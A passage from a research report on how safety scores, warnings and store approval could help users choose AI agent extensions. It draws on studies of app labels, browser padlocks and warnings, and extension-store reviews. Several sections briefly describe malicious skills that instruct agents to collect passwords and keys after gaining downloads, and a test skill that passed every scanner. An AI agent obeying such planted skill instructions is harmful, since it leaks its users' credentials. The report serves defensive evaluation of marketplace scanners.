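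These findings are consistent if people use the formats for different purposes. A grade lets them quickly rank products on one quality, while a list of facts is better for learning whether a thermostat has a microphone or where its recordings go. Users would need similar facts about an agent extension to judge their exposure.

A few separate scores may offer a compromise. The group that ran the earlier app experiments asked expert users to identify the main kinds of risk, then checked the categories with typical users. In *Display of Major Risk Categories for Android Apps*, Moore, Ge and colleagues gave people separate scores for personal privacy, device stability and monetary loss. A higher risk score in any category made people less likely to choose the app. People can apparently use three numbers at once, so a marketplace doesn't have to merge threat and exposure to keep its display simple.

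Linking to the details is unlikely to be enough. Caven and colleagues' participants encountered QR codes about 12,000 times in total and followed them 42 times. In Cranor and colleagues' study, a short lesson on the code's purpose improved people's understanding of it but hardly increased scanning. Clicking a link on a marketplace page takes less effort than scanning a code with a phone, so more people would probably do it. Still, anything most users need to know has to appear beside the score.

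Labels can also lead people to assume features that the labels don't mention. When Caven and colleagues asked participants whether the camera they had chosen had various security features, those who had seen more information were more willing to credit it with unlisted ones. Users might give similar credit to a skill with a detailed scan report, even if the report covers only the skill's instructions and not its scripts.

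### Price, ratings and useful features

Most experiments make the score unusually easy to notice and the alternatives unusually similar. Kelley and colleagues deliberately made the alternatives less alike in two categories. One music app had a famous brand and 50 million downloads, and the two flight trackers had different star ratings. With Privacy Facts on the page, only 29% of people chose the music app with fewer permissions, and 35% chose the flight tracker with fewer. They conclude that brand and ratings either outweigh the privacy information or remove its effect. One participant said the privacy information influenced them only when nothing else distinguished the two apps.

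Johnson and colleagues' participants also gave more weight to useful features than to security. Premium features multiplied the odds of choosing a device by an average of 11.8, compared with 3.56 for an A grade. If these averages apply to a single choice, about three in four people would choose a premium device with no label over a basic one with an A. People would pay extra for most of the labels, typically about 40% of what they would pay for better features. For every device except televisions, they would pay about as much for two of the descriptive labels as for better features.

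A more realistic test found that some people choose safer apps over more popular ones. In *A Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choice*, Momenzadeh and Camp (2019) built a working copy of Android's app store and gave each app in the search results a safety rating of two to five locks. The copy otherwise kept the usual star ratings, download counts and permission screens. Sixty people used it to install apps on tablets, and they systematically chose apps with more locks over apps with better ratings or more downloads.

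Momenzadeh and Camp had no control group, so they compared participants' choices with the ranking of the same apps in the real store. To check whether participants resembled ordinary users, they included flashlights and games, whose lock ratings hardly varied. They expected the locks to change choices mainly among weather and photo apps. This check helps, but download counts in the real store build up over years and partly reflect advertising and earlier rankings. Some of the difference between participants' choices and the store ranking could come from the experimental setting rather than the locks.

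The locks may also have worked better than Privacy Facts because they appeared in the search results, where people were still comparing apps. But participants used the experiment's tablets rather than their own, so they had little reason to worry about their own photos or care whether an app would still suit them in a month.

Johnson and colleagues tried to reduce the problem of imaginary stakes by warning participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay. Emami-Naeini and colleagues argue that only a real incentive solves it. Many agent extensions are free, so choosing a safer one takes time rather than extra money, because the user has to find it while the job waits. None of these experiments put participants under that pressure.

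### When the score is wrong

Momenzadeh and Camp say they claim only that their lock ratings are internally consistent. Caven and colleagues assigned security features to each device and then labeled it to match. These were sensible choices for studying how people respond to labels, but they meant that following the score always counted as success, whereas on a marketplace it helps only if the score is right.

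The effect of errors can be estimated for a choice between one malicious skill and one harmless one. Let *c* be the chance that a person chooses the skill with the better score, and *q* the chance that the harmless skill is the one with the better score. If the scorer's mistakes are unrelated to the person's own judgement, then

chance of choosing the harmless skill = *cq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*).

The first term covers people who follow a correct score, and the second covers people who ignore a wrong one. Suppose 77% of people follow the score, as in Gates and colleagues' experiment. The 62% and 43% in the table are SkillSpector's results from Huang and colleagues' tests. The last column shows what would happen if a better display persuaded 95% of people to follow the score.

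| How often the score ranks the pair correctly | Choose the harmless skill if 77% follow the score | If 95% follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 95% |
| 62% | 56% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 43% | 46% | 44% |

With perfect scores, the display puts users 27 points above a coin toss. With scores as good as SkillSpector's better result, the gain is about 6 points, and a redesigned display that nearly everyone follows adds only another 5. When the score is worse than chance, a more persuasive display does more harm. A marketplace should therefore measure its scanner's accuracy before making the score more prominent.

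Most users decide whether to install one skill, not which of two to pick. For such decisions, researchers who study automated warnings distinguish compliance (acting when the system raises an alarm) from reliance (relaxing when it does not). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while missed dangers make reliance risky.

The following example includes both responses and uses the earlier catalogue of 10,000 skills, 500 of which have a problem, with the scanner error rates that Xiong and Zhang measured. Suppose one person considers each skill, and people would install 80% of skills if there were no scores. Suppose also that a flag lowers that rate to 40% and a clean result raises it to 90%.

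| Scanner | Problem skills installed | Good skills installed |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 400 | 7,600 |
| LLM scanner | 297 | 7,660 |
| VirusTotal | 387 | 7,810 |
| Static analysis | 396 | 8,330 |

The LLM scanner prevents about a quarter of the bad installations without reducing the good ones. Static analysis prevents almost none, because users install more of the problem skills it misses, which cancels out most of the benefit from its correct flags. If a clean result raised the installation rate above about 91%, users would install more problem skills than they would with no score. They would also install many more good ones, so discrimination would improve even as the harm increased.

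The 40% and 90% are assumptions, since nobody has measured either rate for agent extensions. Some reassurance is plausible, though, because nearly every label in Johnson and colleagues' device study made people more willing to choose a product.

An automated aid can also lead people to check less for themselves. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a mostly reliable aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than people with no aid did. A safety score could similarly keep a user from wondering why a recipe converter needs a settings folder. The effect would be smaller for the many users who never inspect a skill at all.

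Users also have little chance of learning from experience how far to trust a score. A person using a navigation app soon notices a wrong turn, but a skill that copies a password may leave no visible sign. A false alarm is just as hard to notice if the user obeys it and never installs the skill. The marketplace would therefore have to publish how often its scores make each kind of error.

### No direct trial on agent extensions

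No published experiment appears to have shown people a safety score while they decided whether to install an agent extension. The studies of skill marketplaces measure skills and scanners. Liu, Wang and colleagues, for example, describe users growing tired of permission prompts as part of explaining how attacks succeed, but they didn't test this on users.

The claim that marketplace scores help people rests on evidence from phone apps and household devices. That evidence suggests a clear score would likely change which skills people install. It is much weaker evidence that people would install fewer harmful skills, because the scanners make many errors and the older experiments included no such errors.

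A direct trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people a task, a catalogue of harmless test skills and a computer set up for the experiment, then randomly vary whether the listings showed no score, one score or separate results for threat and exposure. Some skills would need to contain simulated attacks, and some scores would need to be too high and others too low, at realistic rates. The researchers would record how many good and bad skills people installed and whether they finished the task. If each person made one decision, the trial would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in installations from 80% in one group to 70% in another, at the usual 5% significance level.

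## What browser padlocks and warnings communicate

Web browsers have shown safety signals to the public for decades, and some studies of those signals cover millions of people during ordinary browsing. Browsers have used reassuring marks, such as a padlock, for sites that pass a check, and warnings for sites that look dangerous. A marketplace score has to do both jobs, because a high number reassures people and a low one should deter them.

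### What the padlock certified

The padlock beside a web address meant that the browser had connected to the site over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. In an HTTPS connection, the site presents a certificate, in which an outside organisation confirms that whoever runs the site controls its address. The browser then encrypts the traffic so that nobody in between, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter it. Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, explain that HTTPS protects only the connection, and that the site itself could be malicious or under an attacker's control.

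People once had some reason to take the padlock as a sign that a site was honest, because certificates were hard enough to get that a typical phishing site, which imitates a trusted site to steal passwords, didn't have one. Certificates later became cheap and easy to get. By early 2021, 82.7% of phishing attacks used them, according to the security company PhishLabs, which von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark quote in *It builds trust with the customers*. Honest sites had adopted encryption too. TechSpot reports that by 2023 more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS.

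These two figures give a rough estimate of how informative the padlock still was. If 95% of honest pages and 82.7% of phishing pages had one, seeing a padlock multiplied the odds that a page was a phishing page by 82.7 ÷ 95, or 0.87. Seeing no padlock multiplied them by 17.3 ÷ 5, or about 3.5. The figures come from different years and count different things, so they support only the broad conclusion that a missing padlock was a useful sign of danger while a visible one was little evidence of safety.

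Felt, Reeder and colleagues, mostly at Google, asked 1,329 Chrome users about the symbols in the address bar just after they opened a page. Of the 733 who answered about the green padlock, nearly all associated it with security. About 40% mentioned the browser's connection to the site, and only about 3% wrongly said that the padlock meant the site was trustworthy. But 90% of the respondents were men, and many found the survey through technology news sites, so the general public probably understood less. TechSpot cites a 2021 survey in which only 11% of people knew what the padlock meant.

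The team also surveyed 6,462 people in the United States, showing each person one of 21 combinations of symbol and wording. Only 15% of those who saw a padlock with the word "Secure" thought someone might put malware on their computer. An encrypted connection doesn't protect against malware from the site itself, so many people were reassured about a danger the browser hadn't checked for.

The wording that accompanied the padlock affected how safe people felt. With "Encrypted", the more exact description, 23% said they would feel "not at all safe", compared with 12% for "Secure". Google chose "Secure" for Chrome because it tested well and was less technical. A marketplace that chooses labels by how confident users feel could likewise prefer "safe" to the more exact "no known attack patterns found".

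Wording also mattered more than the symbol. For unencrypted pages, changing the text beside a black circle from "http" to "Not secure" raised the share of people who felt not at all safe from 40% to 58%. Replacing the circle with a red triangle, while keeping the words "Not secure", raised it only to 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### When a reassuring mark is missing

A reassuring mark protects people only if they notice when it isn't there. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested this in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007) with 67 customers of one bank, most of them university students. Each person worked alone at a laptop, looking up information such as the date of the last bank statement. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the others played a role and used test accounts.

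The researchers first hid the padlock and the "https" in the address. The bank also showed each customer a picture they had chosen, placed above the password box, and had repeatedly told customers not to log in without it. For the next task, the researchers replaced this picture with a misspelled maintenance notice. Finally, they showed a full-page Internet Explorer warning that advised people to leave. The table counts only the people whose behaviour the researchers could confirm.

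| Sign of danger | Entered password, all participants | Entered password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Personal picture missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Everyone saw the signs in the same order, so the earlier ones may have made people more suspicious of the last. Still, nobody stopped when the padlock disappeared, even with their own money at stake.

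Patrick, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, objects that the method overstates how often people ignore such signs, because people behave differently in research studies. The study's results partly support him, since 63% of the people playing a role went past the full-page warning, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. His objection is less convincing for the missing padlock, which had no effect in either group. But only 27 people used their own accounts, so the true share who would stop at a missing padlock could be as high as about 10%.

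One participant ignored the full-page warning because the personal picture was on the page. The picture couldn't prove the connection was safe, although several companies had told customers that it did. A reassuring mark can therefore weaken a warning about something else, and a "verified" tick beside a skill's low safety score might do the same.

### Company names in the address bar

Browser makers also tried showing who ran a site. To get an extended validation (EV) certificate, a company went through days or weeks of checks that tied its web address to a legal entity. Browsers then displayed the company's name beside the address, in the hope that someone on a fake PayPal page would notice that "PayPal, Inc." was missing.

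*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested these names outside the laboratory. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid them from 1% of people using the standard version of Chrome and kept them for another 1%, with millions of browsers in each group. People submitted forms at almost the same rate with the name (43.45%) and without it (43.49%), and hiding it is unlikely to have lowered the rate by more than about 0.3 percentage points. Hiding the name also had no clear effect on downloads, use of saved credit cards or how often people closed the page.

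People opened the browser's information panel on 0.25% of page loads when they could see the name and 0.02% when they couldn't, but they rarely did anything once it was open. Some people may have clicked the name by accident, since it was a large target.

All the sites in this experiment were genuine, so it doesn't rule out that a missing name would help someone already suspicious of an odd address. The team's surveys suggest that few people become suspicious. When shown a Google login page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, 85% of 1,180 people identified the site as Google. Seven ways of displaying the address produced no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about logging in. Most of those who felt comfortable cited the page's familiar appearance, which an attacker controls, just as a skill's author controls its description.

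Correct names could mislead people too. One researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company named "Identity Verified", and another researcher obtained one for a "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the well-known payments firm. An honest site could also look wrong, as mint.com did when it displayed the name of its owner, Intuit. The rules for these certificates never required a company to be trustworthy. A marketplace could likewise establish who published Kitchen Units, the recipe converter that steals passwords, without discovering the theft.

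### Why Chrome retired the padlock

In the Chromium Blog post *An Update on the Lock Icon* (May 2023), Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with a "tune" icon, which people associate with settings. The change was due on desktop computers that September. On iPhones, Chrome would remove the padlock without replacing it.

Chrome Unboxed quotes Google as explaining that the padlock dated from a time when encryption was rare. Internet Explorer once interrupted people to tell them that a connection was secure. By 2023, nearly every page had a padlock, so it no longer distinguished one site from another. Google had also redesigned the icon in 2016, but people remained confused about its meaning. In *It's been a really long time coming*, Helme (2023) lists reasons for the new icon, including that it doesn't imply "trustworthy" and is more obviously clickable.

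Chrome had already labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure". Once almost every site passes a check, marking the few that fail gives people more information and takes less of their attention. Skill catalogues that give nearly everything a top grade, as ClaudSkills does, are in a similar position. The comparison is limited because a browser can determine with near certainty whether a connection is encrypted, but a scanner can only estimate whether a skill is dangerous.

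### Warnings that interrupt

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared active warnings, which stop people until they make a choice, with passive ones, which people can overlook. Sixty people came to a laboratory believing the study was about online shopping. They used their own credit cards to buy paper clips on Amazon and a cheap gadget on eBay, then checked their email. Along with the real confirmations, they received a phishing message in which the researchers told them to follow a link or lose the order.

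The link led to a fake login page. Some people got an active warning from Firefox or Internet Explorer, others got a passive box from Internet Explorer, and the rest got no warning.

| Warning | Participants | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning box did no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who had started typing by then closed it by accident. This happened at least once to six of the ten people in that group.

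Both active warnings filled or blocked the page, so interruption alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Internet Explorer's warning looked much like the browser's common warning about faulty certificates. Half of the Internet Explorer users said they had seen the warning before, compared with 20% of Firefox users, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those". The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used instead of assigning them at random, so differences between the groups could have contributed. But the participants' explanations point strongly to the resemblance as a cause.

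A warning can protect people who don't read it. Only 13 of the 20 Firefox users read one in full, yet all 20 left the fake sites. Two Internet Explorer users never read the warning and thought the site was broken, so they closed the window and clicked the link again four or five times, without ever giving away a password. About a third of the people who obeyed a warning still believed that Amazon or eBay had sent the email, and thought they had lost their orders.

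This experiment shows that an active warning can stop people from doing something dangerous. Because all the warnings were correct, it doesn't show how people respond after a run of false alarms.

### Millions of real warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people respond to browser warnings, some of which are false alarms. The study covered 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during May and June 2013. People continued past 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. They continued past 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

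Differences in accuracy probably explain part of this pattern. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list whose false alarms Akhawe and Felt treat as negligible. Certificate warnings are much less reliable, because the browser usually can't tell an attack from a mistake by the site's owner. Someone who ignores one may well be right, so a high rate of ignored warnings is not always a sign of carelessness.

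The difference between the browsers must have other causes. Getting past a certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. Firefox also saved the decision, while Chrome showed the same warning again at the next visit, so Chrome users had more chances to get tired of it. But the extra clicks are not enough to explain the results. For malware and phishing warnings, Firefox required one click and Chrome two, yet people went past Firefox's warnings less often.

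Akhawe and Felt also found signs that technically skilled people ignored warnings more often than others. They inferred skill from clues such as using pre-release browser versions, so this evidence is indirect. But it suggests marketplaces shouldn't count on technical users to take a low score more seriously than other users do.

### Obeying without understanding

Google later tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015) wanted people to understand the risk and decide for themselves. If that failed, they wanted the warning to guide confused people to safety.

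Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* reports that 30.9% of people turned back when shown the old warning, 32.1% when shown one new design, and 58.3% when shown the final design. The final version used what the team called opinionated design, in which the layout and colours make the safe choice prominent and the risky one hard to find. After Chrome adopted it, the share of people who turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

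Understanding hardly improved, and relatively few people grasped what the threat was or which data was at risk, whichever warning text they read. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, the researchers were disappointed because they considered understanding the warnings more important than obeying them.

People may also obey warnings more often without getting better at telling real attacks from false alarms. Suppose that 1% of certificate warnings concern a real attack and that people can't tell which ones. Out of 10,000 warnings, the redesign would protect 25 more people from attacks and turn another 2,475 away from harmless pages. That may be worthwhile in a browser, where leaving a page often does little harm. A marketplace that used the same design for every low score would drive people away from good skills along with bad ones, and each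 refusal could leave someone without a tool they needed.

Better layout therefore can't replace better detection. Felt listed three goals in slides also titled *Improving SSL warnings*, and put "Warn only when under attack" ahead of getting people to understand and follow the advice. According to the slides, many false alarms come from things like a wrong date on the computer, antivirus software, or the login page of a public Wi-Fi network. A browser that recognises one of these causes can tell the user how to fix it instead of showing an attack warning.

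### How people stop seeing warnings

Habituation came up in the interviews about Android permissions and among the Internet Explorer users, but those studies relied on self-reports. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation directly as it developed over days and weeks.

In a five-day laboratory experiment, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) tracked people's eyes while scanning their brains with functional MRI, which uses changes in blood flow to estimate brain activity. The brain normally responds less to a picture it has processed before, an effect called repetition suppression. Some warnings always looked the same, while others were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed from one showing to the next. Temple University (2017), describing the research, reports that repetition suppression occurred with the unchanging warnings but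 not with the polymorphic ones. The paper itself, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, more cautiously reports that polymorphic warnings were substantially more resistant to habituation and kept that advantage for all five days.

Reduced brain activity doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, so the team also ran a three-week field experiment in which people downloaded Android apps and saw permission warnings. By the end, people followed standard warnings much less often. The decline was much slower for polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance, and they kept most of their effect. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) says that small changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

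This is good evidence that a marketplace could slow habituation by varying how its warnings look. But variation only preserves attention and doesn't make the warnings more accurate. If most flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example with a 5% base rate, people who paid attention to every flag might reasonably decide to ignore the next one. Constantly changing designs could also make genuine warnings harder to recognise, and so easier to fake.

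Egelman and colleagues suggest a simpler variation, which is to make serious warnings look different from minor ones so that people don't carry over the habit of dismissing them. If a marketplace uses red for both a missing licence and a stolen password, people get used to ignoring red warnings.

### When a warning works, and where a low score falls short

Browser evidence suggests a warning works best when it is rare, usually right, and shown at the moment of danger, and when it offers a safe way out. No experiment has varied all four conditions together, so their relative importance is uncertain. We can check whether a low safety score on a marketplace listing meets each condition.

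How rare warnings are depends on the scanner and the cut-off. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the skills on ClawHub, which is far too many for a flag to stand out. Warnings are probably uncommon on agentskill.sh, which gives most skills high scores and whose installer warns only about scores below 50. A marketplace can make warnings rarer by moving the cut-off, but it will then miss more attacks.

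Making warnings usually correct is much harder. Suppose 5% of a marketplace's skills had a real problem and its scanner caught 61% of them, as the LLM scanner did in Xiong and Zhang's study. For nine out of ten warnings to be correct, the scanner could flag only about one in 280 good skills. The LLM scanner flagged nearly one in five. Meeting the target would also make warnings rare, putting them on about 3% of listings instead of 21%.

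According to Akhawe and Felt, when an attack is certain, the browser shows an error page that users cannot bypass. It lets users decide whether to proceed only when the warning might be wrong. A marketplace can go further and remove a skill once reviewers have confirmed that it is malicious. Users would then need warnings only for doubtful cases, and those warnings should state that the risk is uncertain.

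A more basic weakness of scores is their timing. A browser shows its warning just before someone types a password into a fake page, but a skill may do its damage weeks after installation, when the agent follows its instructions during an unrelated job. A score on the listing can influence the choice of skill, but it has usually disappeared from view by the time the agent acts. Felt, Reeder and colleagues criticised browsers for a similar lapse, because most returned to a neutral or even positive symbol in the address bar after a user went past a malware warning. A marketplace could avoid this by having the agent keep the warning beside the skill's name after installation.

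Many scores are also passive. They appear beside the stars and download count, where a busy person can miss them as easily as the bank customers failed to notice that the padlock was missing. An installer that asks for confirmation, as agentskill.sh's does for scores below 30, is closer to the active warnings that worked, provided it doesn't interrupt people too often.

The main weakness of a low score is that it doesn't tell users what to do next. Some participants in Egelman and colleagues' study read the passive browser warning but ignored it because they didn't know what to do, and a score of "41 out of 100" has the same problem. The active warnings included advice to leave the site and a button for doing so, but someone who rejects a PDF skill still has invoices to process. A useful warning would therefore point to a safer skill that does the same job, or let the person run this one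 with less access. Similarly, when an otherwise normal page tried to load a component from a dangerous address, Firefox blocked the component and showed the rest of the page without asking the user.

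## What store approval vouches for, and how it goes out of date

A store checks an extension around the time its author submits it, but users may rely on the result for years. At best, approval means that one version met the store's rules when it was checked. The author can later publish an update, change a service that the extension depends on, or sell the extension to someone else, while the badge on the listing stays the same.

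### From submission to removal

Researchers know most about the Chrome Web Store, Google's catalogue of browser extensions. A developer uploads a package containing the extension's code and a manifest, a file that declares the permissions the extension needs. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) explains that Google vets extensions before publication and looks more closely at those that ask for powerful access, such as permission to read every website. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) describes the store's rules, which ban malware, hidden functions, unnecessary permissions and near-duplicate extensions. If Google later finds a violation, it can take the listing down and record the reason. Since version 117, Chrome has used those records to disable malware on users' computers and to warn users about other removed extensions.

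ClawHub reviews skills mainly by automation. After a publisher uploads a skill or links to its source, it is checked with VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector, and then a language model gives the final verdict. According to Koc and colleagues, ClawHub also produces a "skill card" documenting the skill. Digital signatures, which would let users confirm that nobody has altered the files, were still only proposed in mid-2026.

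Koc and colleagues describe this process as a required step before publication, but Pandey and colleagues found no mandatory pre-publication review in ClawHub's documentation. If the process was required, it wasn't strict, because more than a third of the public skills in Koc and colleagues' snapshot had a suspicious or malicious verdict. Users can't assume that a skill passed just because ClawHub lists it.

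When an employee at a company that uses Anthropic's Claude assistant uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Claude scans its contents before anyone in the company can use it. The scan usually finishes within two minutes. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* lists three results: pass, warning and fail. An item that passes installs normally. An item with a warning shows a banner that the user must acknowledge, and an item that fails is blocked unless someone with the right permission overrides the result.

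Many Claude users don't get this check. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that the scan doesn't cover skills that developers upload through its programming interface (API). The table combines the rules from the two pages:

| What someone adds | Does Anthropic scan it? |
|---|---|
| Third-party skill or plugin, Enterprise plan with scanning on | Yes, at each upload or edit |
| The same skill or plugin on a smaller company's Team plan | No |
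| Skill uploaded through the API | No |
| Skill already present when the company turned scanning on | No |
| MCP server, or a skill shared through one | No |
| Any item at a company with certain strict data-handling settings | No |

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Team plans are for 2 to 150 people, while Enterprise plans require at least 20 seats. A ten-person company can use the marketplace, but it would have to buy 20 Enterprise seats to get the malware scan. Customers without the scan have to audit unfamiliar skills themselves, which is hard without security staff. By contrast, Microsoft scans every extension in the marketplace for its VS Code editor, whatever the user pays.

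Even an Enterprise user may find a pass hard to interpret. A skill that passes installs with no extra message, so it probably looks the same as an unscanned skill on a Team plan. The scan also checks only for extensions built to misuse their access. In this report's terms, it assesses threat, and the user still has to assess exposure.

### How long harmful browser extensions stay up

Hsu and colleagues studied extensions that were in the Chrome Web Store between July 2020 and May 2023. Google had removed 10,426 of them, about 4%, for containing malware. On average, 380 days passed between a malicious extension's last update and its removal. Another 184 had known security weaknesses, and the vulnerable versions stayed available for an average of 1,248 days. One malicious extension, TeleApp, had gone more than eight years without an update when Google found the malware.

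Hsu and colleagues treat these figures as minimums, because an extension may have been harmful before its last update. But the figures could be too high for some older extensions, which could load material from a server and so may have turned malicious long after the package's last update.

Moreno and colleagues followed the store from March 2020 to March 2024 and measured how long rule-breaking versions stayed up between publication and removal. The median for malware was 282 days. Google removed only 13% of extensions within a month even for the type of violation it handled fastest. Both studies cover only extensions that got into the store, so neither can show how many harmful submissions Google stopped before publication. That number could be large, so these delays alone don't prove that the initial review was useless.

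Google seems to have made poor use of what it had already learned from removing extensions. Moreno and colleagues compared extensions by their structure and behaviour, and found that 86% of the rule-breaking ones were identical or extremely similar to extensions that Google had already removed. Most of those in the largest groups only changed the wallpaper on new browser tabs, so this figure is better evidence of missed duplicates than of missed malware. Hsu and colleagues found an example in nine screenshot tools with the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, one each in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in that time.

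Stores can also fail to act on one another's removals. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026) found 11 malicious extensions that were still in Microsoft's Edge store after Google had removed them from its own. They stayed there for an average of 551 more days and had almost 134,000 users.

Users' reviews did little to help distinguish malware from benign extensions. Among the extensions with ratings, Hsu and colleagues found a median of 5 stars for benign ones and 4.997 for malware. People can rate whether a screenshot tool takes screenshots, but they rarely see what else it does. Popularity isn't a dependable guide to the safety of agent skills either. On SkillsMP, Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 5.8% of the skills with the fewest stars and 6.6% of those with the most. On ClawHub, the rate fell from 4.6% among the least downloaded skills to 2.0% among the most downloaded,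 so a high download count may be mildly reassuring there.

### A "Featured" extension that began collecting AI chats

Urban VPN Proxy is a free Chrome extension that hides a user's internet address. In December 2025 it had over six million Chrome users, an average rating of 4.7 from 58,000 reviews and Google's "Featured" badge. Koi Security, which investigated it, says the badge meant that the extension had passed manual review and met Google's standards for user experience and design.

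Koi's researchers discovered that the extension was recording people's conversations with ten AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users had no setting to turn this off. The collection began with version 5.5.0 on July 9, 2025, according to TechRadar's *This Google Chrome extension has been silently stealing every AI prompt*. The Decoder reports that the new version installed automatically and kept recording even when the VPN was off. People who had chosen the extension months or years earlier therefore got a very different product without choosing it, and Koi published its findings about five months after the update.

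The same publisher had three other extensions that collected chats. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that all but one of their Chrome and Edge listings carried a "Featured" badge. It also quotes a Koi researcher as saying that the VPN extension warned people about sharing sensitive data with AI companies while sending entire conversations to its own servers.

It isn't clear whether Google failed to review the update or reviewed it and found no violation. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) says the publisher had technically disclosed the collection, though it went far beyond what users would expect. A reviewer who only checked for a disclosure could have approved the update. Users who took the badge as a sign of privacy would have been wrong even if Google had followed its own rules.

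Attackers have used the same sequence on an agent marketplace. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the security company Zenity found copies of existing skills on skills.sh that at first did nothing harmful. Once the copies had many downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords and access keys. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though this total can count the same person several times. A scan of the copies before this change could have been correct and still have given later users no protection.

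### When a service changes behind an approved skill

An extension can also change without an update. This was a weakness in the design of third-party "skills" for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which are voice apps rather than the folders of instructions that AI agents use. Alexa turned speech into a structured request and sent it to a service that the skill's developer controlled. That service determined Alexa's reply, so the developer could change the reply without updating the skill.

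For *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues collected 90,194 different skills from seven national stores and examined how Amazon certified them. Amazon tested whether a skill worked as its description claimed, whether its name infringed a brand, whether any required privacy policy link worked, and whether an outside server refused requests that didn't come from Amazon. Developers had to recertify a skill if they changed its spoken commands, but not if they changed the code that produced its answers.

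To test this, the researchers published a trip-planning skill that didn't ask for personal details. After Amazon approved it, they changed the service so that the skill asked users for their phone number. Amazon's permission system for phone numbers didn't apply when a skill asked the user aloud. The researchers collected no data from users and told Amazon what they had found.

The developer name shown on a listing was also unreliable. Lentzsch and colleagues registered developer accounts under well-known company names, and Amazon published their skills under "Microsoft", "Samsung", "Ring" and others, but blocked an attempt to use "Philips". The researchers suspected that the outcome depended on which employee handled the review.

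These experiments show that such changes were possible, but not how many real developers made them. Amazon may have changed its process since then. The problem remains wherever an approved listing relies on a server that someone else runs, as is the case with many MCP servers. A marketplace can record which tools such a server offers today, but it can't inspect code that stays on the owner's computers, and the owner can replace that code at any time.

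### Why approval can go out of date faster for agents

Browser makers have partly closed this gap. Manifest V3, the latest version of Chrome's extension format, requires developers to put everything the extension needs inside the package, so reviewers can at least examine all the code that a given version will run.

A similar rule would be harder to apply to skills. Some are useful because they send the agent to read something current, such as a product's online manual. Whoever controls the manual can influence what the agent does, even if the skill's own files never change. A marketplace that banned all outside text would lose many legitimate skills.

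Skills also rely on dependencies, which are components made by other people that a program downloads and uses. Unless a skill pins a dependency by specifying one exact version, two people who install the skill a month apart may get different code. Of the listings that Pandey and colleagues scanned, 2,871 declared at least one dependency, and 2,830 of these (99%) left at least one unpinned. Those 2,830 listings make up 45% of the whole sample. In 75 listings, a dependency came from a host that an outsider might be able to take over.

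Developers often leave dependency versions open to let users receive bug fixes, so an unpinned dependency isn't a sign of malice. Most new versions of most components are harmless. The 99% figure measures how commonly a skill's code can change without anyone editing the skill, not how often such a change has hurt anyone.

Sometimes the reviewed files are little more than installation instructions. In its audit of a skill that installs a plugin called MoltGuard, ClawHub warns that installation will download code that isn't in the skill's files, and advises people to review that code separately. The warning is useful, but a short verdict next to the skill's name would still cover only the files the scanners had.

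In June 2026, the security company AIR said that a harmless demonstration skill had passed every scanner the company tried and reached about 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

### Who applies for a badge

A badge can mislead people even if nothing changes after approval, because the least trustworthy publishers may be the most eager to get one. Economists call this adverse selection. A well-known company gains little from a badge because people already trust it, while an untrustworthy publisher may gain many customers.

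*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this idea on about half a million popular websites. Some displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine, which charged websites for certification. Edelman compared the certifiers' membership lists with results from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested websites for spam, unwanted software and other harmful behaviour.

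| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |
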